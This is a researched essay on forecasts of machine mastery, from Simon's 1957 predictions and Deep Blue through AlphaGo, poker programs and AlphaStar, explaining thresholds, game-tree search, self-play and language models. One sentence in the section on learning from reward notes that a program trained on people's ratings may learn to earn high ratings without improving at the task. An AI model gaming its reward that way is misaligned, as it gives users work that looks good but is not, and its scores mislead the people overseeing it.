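# Which tasks machines master after games: forecasts and evidence from chess to language, music and expert judgement

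## What it means for a machine to master a domain

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require thought in people. Since the 1950s, researchers and commentators have tried to predict which human skills such machines would acquire, in what order and when. For much of that time, chess was their main reference point. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and forecasters then had to consider what machines would master next.

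Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, put that question to games researchers a few months after the match. Even among games, computers' strength varied. They already led in checkers, several backgammon programs ranked among the world's top twenty players, and a promising bridge program had just entered its first serious tournament. Computers were still far from mastering Go, a game in which players surround territory with black and white stones.

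A forecast of what machines will master next usually combines an order of tasks, a date for each task, and an inference from success in one domain (a kind of task with its own standard of success) to success in another. Each can be right or wrong separately, as forecasts about Go show. Johnson (1997), in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, reported that amateurs with perhaps a year's experience could still beat the best Go programs, so Go would clearly come after chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested it would take a hundred years, maybe longer. Johnson also wrote that a machine beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. The predicted order was right,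 but the date was off by about eighty years, and the inference looks doubtful because AlphaGo could only play Go.

Observers in 1997 also disagreed about what chess implied for other tasks. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Peterson that the lesson of chess applied widely because it showed that brute computing force is a practical way to do things. *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in the journal Science, treated the amount of computation involved as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. Peterson also noted that programs that learned by playing themselves had succeeded at backgammon but had generally failed at chess, checkers and Go. Twenty years later, DeepMind unveiled a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself. The earlier failures were much stronger evidence about the methods and computers of the 1990s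 than about Go.

### Five thresholds

None of these claims means much until the forecaster says what counts as falling. At least five thresholds of mastery are in common use, often without a label:

- **Acceptable work.** The machine produces complete work that someone who wanted it could use. In chess, that is a full legal game with some sense to it.
- **A typical practitioner.** The machine does about as well as an ordinary person who practises the skill.
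- **The best human.** The machine equals or beats the strongest living person.
- **Preference in blind comparison.** Judges who do not know which work came from the machine choose it over a person's.
- **Replacement in practice.** People who used to rely on other people for the work now rely on the machine.

Machines do not meet the five standards of mastery in a fixed order. A machine can win blind comparisons against ordinary practitioners and still fall well short of the best ones. It can also replace people who did the work better, if it is cheap enough.

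### When did chess fall?

Machine mastery of chess is unusually easy to date because chess players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated R₁ should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) points per game against a player rated R₂, with a draw worth half a point. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 rating points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, puts a beginner at around 800, an average player at 1500, professional level at 2200 and the highest human rating on record at 2882.

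Machines played acceptable chess almost as soon as they could play. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, and AI Impacts puts its Elo rating near 800, though it warns that the figure comes from an unsourced chart. A program that five MIT freshmen started in 1959 could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

The typical practitioner is harder to define, because it depends on who is counted. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer recounts for ChessBase that in 1967 Mac Hack, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, beat a player rated about 1500 and won a class prize at a local tournament. The museum gives Mac Hack's rating as 1400, while Greenblatt remembered 1523. Both figures are close to the rating of an average tournament player.

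If "practitioner" means someone of professional strength, the date moves to the early 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory credits Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine, as the first to reach master level, with a rating of 2250. Some histories credit a rival, Cray Blitz. One of Cray Blitz's developers explained in an online discussion, *Question about Program called Belle*, that Belle received the official master's certificate in 1983, while Cray Blitz had the rating but had played about five games too few to qualify.

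In November 1988, Bent Larsen of Denmark became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. His opponent was Deep Thought, built by a student team at Carnegie Mellon, as team member Feng-hsiung Hsu reported in the AIList Digest (1988) a few weeks later. Another Carnegie Mellon machine, HiTech, had beaten the veteran grandmaster Arnold Denker that September, but in a short match rather than a tournament. A first win proves little, however. Deep Thought tied for first place in the event, yet Hsu's message gives its record in rated games against grandmasters as one win and two losses. A year later Kasparov beat it in both games of a short match.

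Most people date the defeat of the best human chess player to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that this would take ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. But the match is weaker evidence of the machine's superiority than its fame suggests. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, and would have lost by the same score if one of its wins had been a loss. Kasparov had won their 1996 match 4–2, so he scored 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games, though IBM had improved the machine between matches. AI Impacts also argues, based on ratings, that winning the match does not imply Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times reported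 that experts were still debating whether the match had settled anything.

Champions drew matches against programs for a while, then quickly fell behind. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. Ruslan Ponomariov's win in November 2005 is the last known human victory over a top program under normal tournament conditions. In late 2006 Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in the last major match between a champion and a program.

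AI Impacts also arrives at 2006, but by comparing ratings. The program Rybka reached 2902 that year on a Swedish list of computer ratings, compared with 2851 for Kasparov. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the 51-point gap is weak evidence by itself, but later progress removed the doubt. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. If ratings from the two pools are treated as comparable, that predicts a score of about 98% against a player with the highest human rating ever recorded.

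Chess has no date for blind comparison, because nobody needs a panel of judges to say who won. It has no date for replacement either. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever and that the human world championship draws larger audiences than before. He argues that this is because people never valued the game for sheer performance. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and similarly argue that AI has improved human performance more than it has replaced it. It is unclear how far this applies to other work, because professional chess players sell a contest between people, whereas someone who orders a translation mostly just wants the translation.

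People who agree on every fact can still say that machines mastered chess in 1967, 1983, 1997 or 2006, or that they never mastered it in the sense that matters for jobs. The time between levels of skill also varies by domain. In the comparison by AI Impacts (2020), machines took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman chess and more than 30 years to do the same in Go, but only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in sorting photographs into categories. So a machine that has just reached the ordinary human level might be decades from the best human level, or almost there.

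### Novels and symphonies

The rules of chess define the result of a game, so spectators who disagree about it can check the board. No such rules determine whether one novel or symphony is better than another. If six readers in ten prefer the machine's novel, the other four are not mistaken, and a different group may split differently. The Elo formula could turn these preferences into a rating for each novelist, but the rating would reflect the judges' taste as much as the books.

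Each threshold therefore requires decisions that chess did not. A story that satisfies a casual reader may not satisfy an editor. A "typical novelist" might be anyone who has finished a manuscript, or only those whom a publisher pays. Judges may also disagree about who is the best, since admirers of one great composer may be indifferent to another. Blind comparison probably transfers best to the arts, because judges only have to make a choice. But the result can still depend on who the judges are, how long a passage they read, and how many attempts the machine's developers discarded before submitting one. The discarded attempts raise a problem similar to that of Deep Thought's win over Larsen, because one success shows what a machine can do, but readers also need to know how often it failed.

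Measurement is awkward even where answers are easier to check. The independent project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to time machines' progress from the worst human level to the best on several tasks, and partly gave up. Developers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals, so nobody knew when the programs had passed ordinary players, and on other tasks machines and people differed in kind more than in degree. Image classification looks cleaner, but only at first. In February 2015 a Microsoft system made errors on 4.94% of a standard set of photographs, against a reported 5.1% for humans. Researchers have since found that around 6% of the labels in that collection are wrong, which makes a lead of 0.16 points hard to take seriously. (By the end of the year Microsoft had the error rate down to 3.6%, a more convincing margin.)

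### How machines acquire a skill

Which tasks machines master early depends a good deal on the method, and a few methods account for most of the progress since the 1950s.

Search means generating possible moves or answers and comparing where they lead. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions, for instance by counting pieces, then works backwards, assuming the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. If move A leads to +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0, the program plays B because its worst case is better. Deep Blue used a much more refined form of this procedure. The number of positions grows quickly with depth. At Johnson's figure of about 35 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead produces about 1.5 million positions. The method also needs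 a full list of options and a usable way to score them, and both are missing when the task is to continue a half-written novel.

Learning from examples suits tasks for which nobody can write down good rules, such as recognising a dog in a photograph. The usual tool is a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. The network takes in a picture and produces a guess. The training procedure compares the guess with the correct label, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the developers test the network on new pictures. In the yearly ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories, the winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. These networks tend to fail on cases that their examples did not cover, such as blurred or oddly lit pictures.

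A program that learns from reward doesn't need model answers. It acts, receives a score, and changes so that the actions that led to good scores become more likely. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned this way from a very large number of games against itself, a method known as self-play. Peterson also noted a weakness of self-play, which is that some situations never arise when a program meets only itself, and a human expert can steer the game towards them. A bigger limit is the difficulty of obtaining a reward outside games. A finished game supplies one automatically, but for an essay or a song, developers have to collect people's ratings or train a second program to predict them. The learner may then get better at earning high ratings without getting better at the task.

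A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Further training, on examples of good answers and on rewards, teaches the model to carry out requests. Deep Blue could only play chess, but one language model can translate, summarise, argue and write verse, because its training text contained all of these. Progress on one task may now come from the same training that improves the others, which changes the problem of inferring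 progress in one domain from progress in another.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model keeps most of what it has learned while its parameters shift to fit the new material, so a few thousand pages may be enough, where training from scratch would require far more. A developer might fine-tune a general model on medical records, or on a novelist's collected works to make its prose more like that writer's. The fine-tuned model can differ a lot from the original, so a judgement of a language model's fiction applies to the version whose writing the judges read.

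## Early forecasts that tied chess to music, theorems and general intelligence

Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion was one of four predictions he made in the same speech. On 14 November, in Pittsburgh, he addressed a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan such things as factory schedules. Simon did the talking, but Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the speech as joint work. (Allen Newell was his collaborator at the RAND Corporation.) The blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts, including the predictions. Within ten years, Simon said:

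- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone can state it in numbers and solve it by a known, feasible calculation. Most executive decisions don't fit this definition. A sick-leave policy consists of words rather than numbers, the goals of a public relations department are vague, and nobody has a workable procedure for most practical problems. Simon and Newell thought that computers could handle these ill-structured problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing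 an answer. They probably gave chess, proofs and counterpoint the same deadline because, if one general approach worked for all three, there was no strong reason to expect machines to master one decades before the others.

Simon admitted that there were still very few working examples. The best documented was the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs of theorems. It worked by trial and error, comparing its current state with its goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from A. One computer played a fair game of checkers, several could play chess at a basic level, and one designed small electric motors to order. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and Simon had heard from "a competent judge"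 that the result was aesthetically interesting.

These examples were decent evidence that computers could do more than arithmetic, but they gave little support for a ten-year deadline. Most of them show a machine doing acceptable work or worse, whereas the chess prediction required a machine to beat the best human, and nobody in 1957 knew how long that improvement would take.

### Bellman's objection

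The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the speech in the same journal a few months later. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens by mockingly advising anyone who wants honour as a prophet to "Never make negative predictions." Simon had said that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Bellman's main complaint, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, was that it was irresponsible to use those words of machines without carefully stating what they meant.

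In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) grouped a critic's charges into three, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They also defended their vocabulary. They wrote that they had given no special explanation of the words they applied to machines because they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to humans.

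Bellman had the stronger argument, though his objection doesn't apply to every prediction. "Learn" is a generous word for what a program does when it separates O from A, and insisting on the word's ordinary human meaning makes the claim bolder but no clearer. The chess prediction is clear, since a program either is world champion or isn't. But "important" is vague as a test for a theorem, and so is "considerable aesthetic value" for music. If the interest of one competent judge were enough, the music prediction had already come true when Simon made it.

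### How the four predictions turned out

The deadline for the chess forecast was November 1967, when Mac Hack was still playing at the level of an average tournament player. Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match almost thirty years later, but it did not win the title.

Machines took longer to prove important new theorems. The undisputed cases date from the 2020s, more than half a century after the deadline. Newell and Simon named the Logic Theorist as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, but the journal rejected the paper.

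No single date marks when Simon's forecast about music came true, because he did not say which critics had to agree or how many. A generous scorer might choose the 1990s, when a program by the composer David Cope fooled some trained listeners, but that would still be about three decades late.

The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would be written as programs, but psychologists were slow to accept this approach. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was running no simulations of thought as late as 1969, even though its co-founder George Miller favoured the approach. The center's computer was in use for about 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. At Simon's university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed away. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance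 of the idea that the mind is a kind of computer to the arrival of personal computers in laboratories in the late 1970s. But psychologists can accept that idea without writing most of their theories as programs, so the prediction arguably remains unfulfilled.

All four forecasts missed their dates. Their order is harder to score because Simon and Newell put all four in the same decade and didn't rank them. Anyone ranking the three machine skills by the evidence in the speech would probably have put theorems first, since Simon and Newell had a working theorem-proving program but could say only that other people's machines knew the rudiments of chess. Theorems came last of the three, so a demonstration at a low level was a poor guide to how far away the high level was.

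In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He didn't elaborate. A charitable reading is that he cared more about whether machines could do these things than about when. He did well on chess, theorems and probably music by that standard, but this reading ignores the phrase "within ten years", which appeared in every prediction.

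Two years earlier, he had been more specific about what went wrong with chess. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on Kasparov's 1996 win over Deep Blue carried by The Spokesman-Review, he explained that he had not understood that brute force would bring machines level with people. He had expected selectivity, a sense of which few moves deserve attention, to do that, and had helped design a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking.

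### Hofstadter's bored chess player

Bellman's joke about negative predictions has some truth in it, because a single event can disprove a forecast that something won't happen, while a forecast that something will happen can still come true after its deadline. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, made a negative forecast about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his Pulitzer Prize-winning book on minds, mathematics and music.

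In a passage quoted in Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone at it. He allowed that some program might one day do so, but he expected it to be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry. He argued that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", that is, to step back from a task and see it as a whole, and he thought that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a chessboard.

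Hofstadter was, if anything, firmer about music. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he looks back on his 1979 view that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time. He had called the idea of a cheap mass-produced box turning out new Bach or Chopin "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit", and he thought music would be the last thing AI mastered. According to an announcement by UC Santa Cruz (1996), he held that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep and original music or become world chess champion.

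Hofstadter's forecasts for chess and music therefore depended on the same view. According to the New York Times report, he had treated chess in the book as a creative pursuit with no ceiling on excellence, like composing or literature. In *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, Hofstadter (2001) explains that he had believed great skill at chess was closely tied to being human. Deep Blue had shown that a pure chess engine was enough, and he wrote of having to eat humble pie.

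### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the case for reading general intelligence into chess looks like this:

1. Playing the best chess requires a player to perceive patterns on the board, as masters do.
2. Perceiving such patterns requires general intelligence.
3. Therefore a machine that plays the best chess has general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a champion program that can do nothing else shows that at least one is false. Both premises were plausible. In 1996 Kasparov played at least as well as a computer while examining far fewer positions, apparently because he recognised at once which lines were hopeless. Simon made a similar assumption about selectivity. He and Hofstadter drew opposite conclusions about how soon a machine would win, but both expected it to choose moves in something like the way a grandmaster does.

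Deep Blue mainly undermined the claim that the best chess requires the perception of patterns. The machine won by brute force, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), which excerpts James Somers's profile of Hofstadter. An essay in the Washington Examiner reports that Deep Blue compared 36 billion final positions for a move, and adds that programs taught to recognise patterns had been "a bust at chess". According to Davis, the machine had no notion of a fork or a gambit, and could not have said whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

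Simon would have disputed part of that description. He told the New York Times that Deep Blue also had a sophisticated way of evaluating positions and could discard useless lines early, and he was willing to call the result thinking. Both accounts can be right, because people had written knowledge about good and bad positions into the program. Its play did draw on patterns of a sort, but the machine did not have to notice or generalise anything itself. The premise holds only if any useful way of scoring a position counts as perception, and that would be no reason to infer general intelligence.

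One could still defend the link between perception and general intelligence by arguing that brute force happened to work in chess, but that a machine that really learned to see patterns would have to be generally intelligent. Johnson's 1997 remark that a machine beating a human champion at Go would be a sign of AI approaching real intelligence rests on a similar idea, since Go has too many possible moves for brute force to get far.

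This defence no longer works now that programs can learn patterns. The neural networks that matched people at sorting photographs could do little else, and AlphaGo, which had learned to judge Go positions, could play only Go. DeepMind then used self-play to train a related program, AlphaZero, on chess. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, while examining far fewer positions. AlphaZero still searched, so its win doesn't show that pattern recognition alone is enough for the best chess. But it had the kind of perception that Hofstadter's argument needed, without having general intelligence.

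### Does chess then say nothing about other skills?

Many people immediately concluded that because chess does not require general intelligence, we can learn nothing from it. The Dish reports that Hofstadter's response was "so what?", since in his view Deep Blue had no bearing on what thinking is. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times that a machine's superiority at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator's at sums. He said that chess, unlike football or war, had perfect information and an optimal move in every position.

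Searle's point about perfect information is a good reason not to expect the same method to work everywhere. But the broader conclusion doesn't follow, because winning at chess could still be useful evidence about many other things even though it doesn't prove general intelligence.

Before Deep Blue, Hofstadter had grouped chess with music and literature because he thought excellence in all three drew on the whole of a person. In 1996 he said that a machine could get round deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings", but he still placed music and literature out of reach because they deal with mortality, resignation and joy. Perhaps they do, but chess had just shown that a machine can reach the result without whatever people use to reach it. That should lower confidence in the same argument about composing, even if it leaves open how a composing program would work.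 Moving chess out of the group after the match protects the conclusion about music but makes it harder to test. In *Intuition pumps and other tools for thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett mocks this move by saying that chess is trivial compared to art "now that the World Chess Champion is a computer".

Dennett also questions the assumption that Deep Blue and Kasparov had nothing in common. Nobody, not even Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move, so there was no evidence that his methods were entirely unlike the machine's. Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines* quotes Dennett asking those who denied that computers really play chess what really playing it would be. But ignorance about Kasparov's brain is no evidence of similarity either, and Davis had pointed to one apparent difference. In 1996 Kasparov worked out where Deep Blue was weak and changed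 his play to exploit it. He still lost the following year, though Davis had already argued that the ability to abstract would matter far beyond chess, whoever won the next match.

Methods can also carry over to other tasks when the skill itself does not. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes Deep Blue as a starting point for other work, including programs for Go. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves and replies, but it used what it had learned to choose which ones to examine.

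How much success at chess carries over depends on the task. After the 1996 match, Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future in California asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and suggested a computer that plays Go or one that can complete a tax return without triggering an audit. Deep Blue was a fair reason to expect the first eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect the second, because looking ahead requires a list of legal moves, which a box of receipts doesn't provide.

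## Why games were an early target

A chess program can look ahead because the rules define every legal move at each turn. The mathematician Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the case for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before anyone had a working program. He gave four reasons for starting with chess: the rules fix both the allowed moves and the goal, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, most people believe that playing it well takes thought, and its separate squares and turns suit a digital computer. He conceded that a chess program might have no practical use, but he hoped it would lead to machines that route telephone calls, translate languages or orchestrate a melody, all of which he thought possible in the immediate future.

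Chess is a closed domain, meaning its rules, possible moves and results are fully specified. A short record can describe a position completely by listing where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts about castling, the last move and the rule for draws. A program can also practise easily, by playing itself many times or replaying a game from any move with a different choice. By contrast, a doctor can't return a patient to the first appointment to test whether another treatment would have worked better.

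In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that if a program can check a proposed solution to a problem, it can solve the problem by testing every possible answer. All such problems are trivial in that sense, but the testing takes far too long. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search at 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess, and added that even a computer built from every particle in the galaxy could not finish the chess search. Games therefore gave researchers a problem that they could state exactly but could not solve by exhaustive search alone.

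Games also attracted public interest. In the nineteenth century, crowds watched the Maelzel Chess Automaton, which was supposedly a machine but had a chess master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that it was a fake, but partly because it sometimes lost, and he assumed that a real chess machine would always win. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Computer chess drew similar interest, and matches against world champions were widely reported, so chess probably received more money and talent than its practical value would have attracted. The chess rating system also gave researchers thousands of people of known strength to measure a program against.

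### Searching a game tree

The possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those branch like a tree. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. This shape and the worst case for each move match a diagram in Shannon's paper; the other scores below are arbitrary.

1. The program lists White's moves and Black's replies, which gives nine end positions.
2. It scores each end position from White's point of view. The replies to A lead to +1, +4 and +6, the replies to B lead to −7, +2 and +8, and the replies to C lead to −6, 0 and +3.
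3. It passes the scores back up the tree. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so A is worth +1, B is worth −7 and C is worth −6. White plays A.
4. It cuts useless branches. Once the program knows that A is worth +1, it looks at the first reply to B and finds −7. B can't be worth more than that, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program skips them. It drops C after one reply for the same reason.

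With the cuts, the program scores five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. How many positions the program skips depends on the order in which it looks at the replies. If it had started with the reply to B that scores +8, it would have had to score another reply to B.

The savings grow quickly in a real game. At 35 legal moves per turn, a program that always happened to look at the best move first would need to score only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million end positions four turns ahead. It has to establish two things:

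- Its chosen move guarantees a certain score. For this it needs one move of its own at each turn but all 35 of the opponent's replies, or 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 lines.
- No other move guarantees more. For this it needs all 35 of its own moves but only one good reply to each, which is another 1,225 lines.

The two sets share one line, so the total is 2,449. By the same arithmetic, a search eight turns deep would need about 3 million end positions instead of more than 2 trillion. A real program doesn't have the best move in advance, so it uses a rule of thumb, such as trying captures first, and achieves part of this reduction.

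Shannon suggested scoring a chess position by adding up each side's pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. He then subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted Black's total from White's. If White is a knight ahead but has two more weak pawns and four fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.4 = +1.6.

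Shannon warned that such a formula misleads in the middle of an exchange. A player who has just captured a queen seems to be winning easily, even if the opponent is about to capture one in return. He therefore also described a selective program, which would follow forcing lines to a quiet position and ignore moves that looked pointless. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers preferred selective search, but by the 1970s computers were fast enough for programs that examined every move to overtake selective ones. Simon had shared the early preference for selective search.

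### What Deep Blue added

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Deep Blue as combining alpha-beta pruning with a complex, hand-written scoring function. The design resembled Shannon's, but IBM's team added speed, with 480 custom chips that together examined up to about 200 million positions a second. The scoring function had thousands of terms, while Shannon's example had a handful. The machine also followed forcing lines much further than quiet ones, and it could consult a large collection of grandmaster games in the opening.

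Little of this helps with Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so four turns produce about 3.9 billion lines. That number is often given as the reason Go was harder, but it explains only part of the difficulty. With ideal cutting, a program would need to examine about 125,000 end positions, which Deep Blue could have done in a fraction of a second. The bigger problem was step 2, because nobody managed to write a good scoring formula. All Go stones are worth the same, so counting them is a poor guide to who is ahead, and a stone may only prove useful a hundred moves later.

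### How AlphaGo learned to judge positions

For AlphaGo, DeepMind used neural networks to learn what people couldn't write down. It trained one network on positions from human games to predict a strong player's move, then improved it through self-play. It trained a second network on the resulting games to estimate which side would win from a given position. The first network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and the second largely took the place of a scoring formula.

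The search also changed. Instead of examining every line to a fixed depth, AlphaGo repeatedly followed one promising line, judged where it ended and updated its averages. At each position it took the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far of lines that begin with the move, P is the probability that the first network gives the move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A likely move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and 80 tries scores 0.57. A less likely move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and 10 tries scores 0.63, so the program tries it next. The formula favours moves that have done well, but it also returns the program to moves it may have dismissed too early.

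AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without human games. It started with a single untrained network that played against itself, using search to choose each move. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the developers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the same loop in AlphaZero, the later version that also learned chess. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

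The method depends on quick practice and exact results, which only a closed domain offers. If a referee had needed an hour to decide who won each game, those three days of training would have taken more than 500 years.

### Poker and StarCraft

In poker, a player can't see the opponent's cards, so a program has to act without full information about the position. It also can't pick the best move for each hand separately. If it bet only with strong cards, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet, so it has to bluff at the right rate.

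Most of the successful programs used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Next time it plays scissors with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. It keeps adding up its regrets, and over many rounds against a copy of itself its average play approaches one-third for each choice, which no opponent can exploit. In poker the program does this at every decision.

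*AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes how PsOpti, a University of Alberta poker program, played a fixed strategy in 2002 and lost to the professional Gautam Rao, who exploited its failure to adapt. PsOpti's developers concluded that a program would almost certainly have to model its opponents to surpass all human players. In 2015 the same university's Cepheus became effectively unbeatable at two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, using a fixed strategy and no model of its opponent. The developers, like Hofstadter with chess, had been wrong to treat one good way to play as the only way.

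No-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, followed quickly. Carnegie Mellon's Claudico finished in a statistical tie with professionals in a 2015 contest, though it sometimes made odd bets, such as $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and one of them said it felt like playing someone who could see his cards. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

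StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only the parts of the map their own units can see. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then trained against a league of other versions of itself. DeepMind trained some members of the league only to find weaknesses in the main program. This partly addressed a problem Peterson had described in 1997, that some situations never arise when a program plays only against itself. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaStar rivalled top professionals by 2019, which is a lower bar than beating the best player in the world.

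### What predicts the order of games?

The table gives rough dates for when a program reached or came close to the level of the best players. For poker, the third column shows the number of situations in which a player has to make a decision.

| Game | Program and date | Positions | Chance | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook, 1994 | 10²⁰ | No | No |
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon and successors, 1990s | 10²⁰ | Yes | No |
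| Othello | Logistello, 1997 | 10²⁸ | No | No |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997, or Deep Fritz, 2006 | 10⁴³ | No | No |
| Poker, two players, fixed bets | Cepheus, 2015 | 10¹⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016–17 | 10¹⁷⁰ | No | No |
| Poker, two players, no limit | Libratus, 2017 | 10¹⁶¹ | Yes | Yes |
| Poker, six players, no limit | Pluribus, 2019 | Larger still | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | No agreed count | Slight | Yes |

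Among games with no chance and no hidden information, the number of possible positions is a good predictor of the order in which machines beat the best human players. From fewest positions to most, the games are checkers, Othello, chess and Go, and machines won in nearly that order. The exception was Othello, where Logistello beat the world champion about three months after Deep Blue's chess match. But these are only four games, and the number of positions is a poor guide to how much time passed between the wins.

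A game's size is a very poor predictor of when machines will master it if the game has hidden cards. Fixed-bet poker has far fewer decision points than checkers has positions, yet machines mastered it about twenty years after checkers. No-limit poker is about 10¹⁴⁷ times larger than fixed-bet poker, but mastering it took only two more years.

Chance made less difference than one might expect. Looking ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation because each roll of the dice allows a different set of moves. But the dice probably also helped TD-Gammon learn, because they led its practice games into varied positions without anyone having to arrange them.

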